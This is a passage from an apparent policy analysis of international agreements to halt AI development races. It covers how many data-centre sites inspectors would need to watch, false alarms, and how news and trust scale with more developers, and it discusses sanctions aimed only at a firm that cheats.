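The number of sites may be a bigger burden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Stationing two resident inspectors at each site would take 670 to 2,650 people for the large sites alone, and 20,000 to 60,000 if the agreement also covered the small ones. These estimates count only known data centres, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings each use at least as much electricity as a 100-kilowatt site.

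More sites also produce more false alarms. If monitoring wrongly signals a breach at 1% of sites each month, 1,000 sites produce ten false alarms a month and 20,000 produce 200. Inspectors would have to investigate each one before the other developers lost patience and resumed work. More sensitive monitoring detects breaches sooner but usually gives inspectors more false alarms to investigate. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that every signal firms receive is correct, so its firms never face this problem.

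News also takes longer to reach everyone when there are more parties. Suppose a builder stops and each of the others learns of it independently, after the same average delay. With four others, the last one learns after about 2.1 average delays, and with nineteen, after about 3.5. If each instead waits to see the previous one stop, the last of nineteen others learns after nineteen average delays.

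Having more builders also requires more trust in each one, because a shared danger remains if even one never stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, when news is instant, stopping first is worthwhile if the only rival has a 5% chance of being willing to follow. If the payoffs stayed the same, each of four independent rivals would need a 47% chance, and each of nineteen would need an 85% chance.

The two-firm results also depend on where the danger comes from and whether stopping is permanent. If firms behind the leader add to the danger, one firm's exit makes the race safer for the rest, and Fudenberg and Koh suspect this could encourage them to race for longer. If a dangerous system stays dangerous after development stops, a uniformly higher risk can prolong the race, because firms have less future left to protect. If a firm can resume after stopping, the upper limit of 3.47 no longer holds,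 and threats to resume could keep a race going past that limit or persuade both firms to stop much earlier.

Responding to a breach is also harder with more builders. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms keeps to the agreed pace because the other would start racing if it cheated. With only two firms, carrying out that threat harms no one else who kept the promise. With twenty, if one cheats and the rest start racing, the nineteen that did nothing wrong end up in the race they feared. A penalty aimed only at the cheat, such as cutting off its supply of chips, would let the other nineteen keep holding back, provided that inspectors can identify the cheat while its lead is still small.
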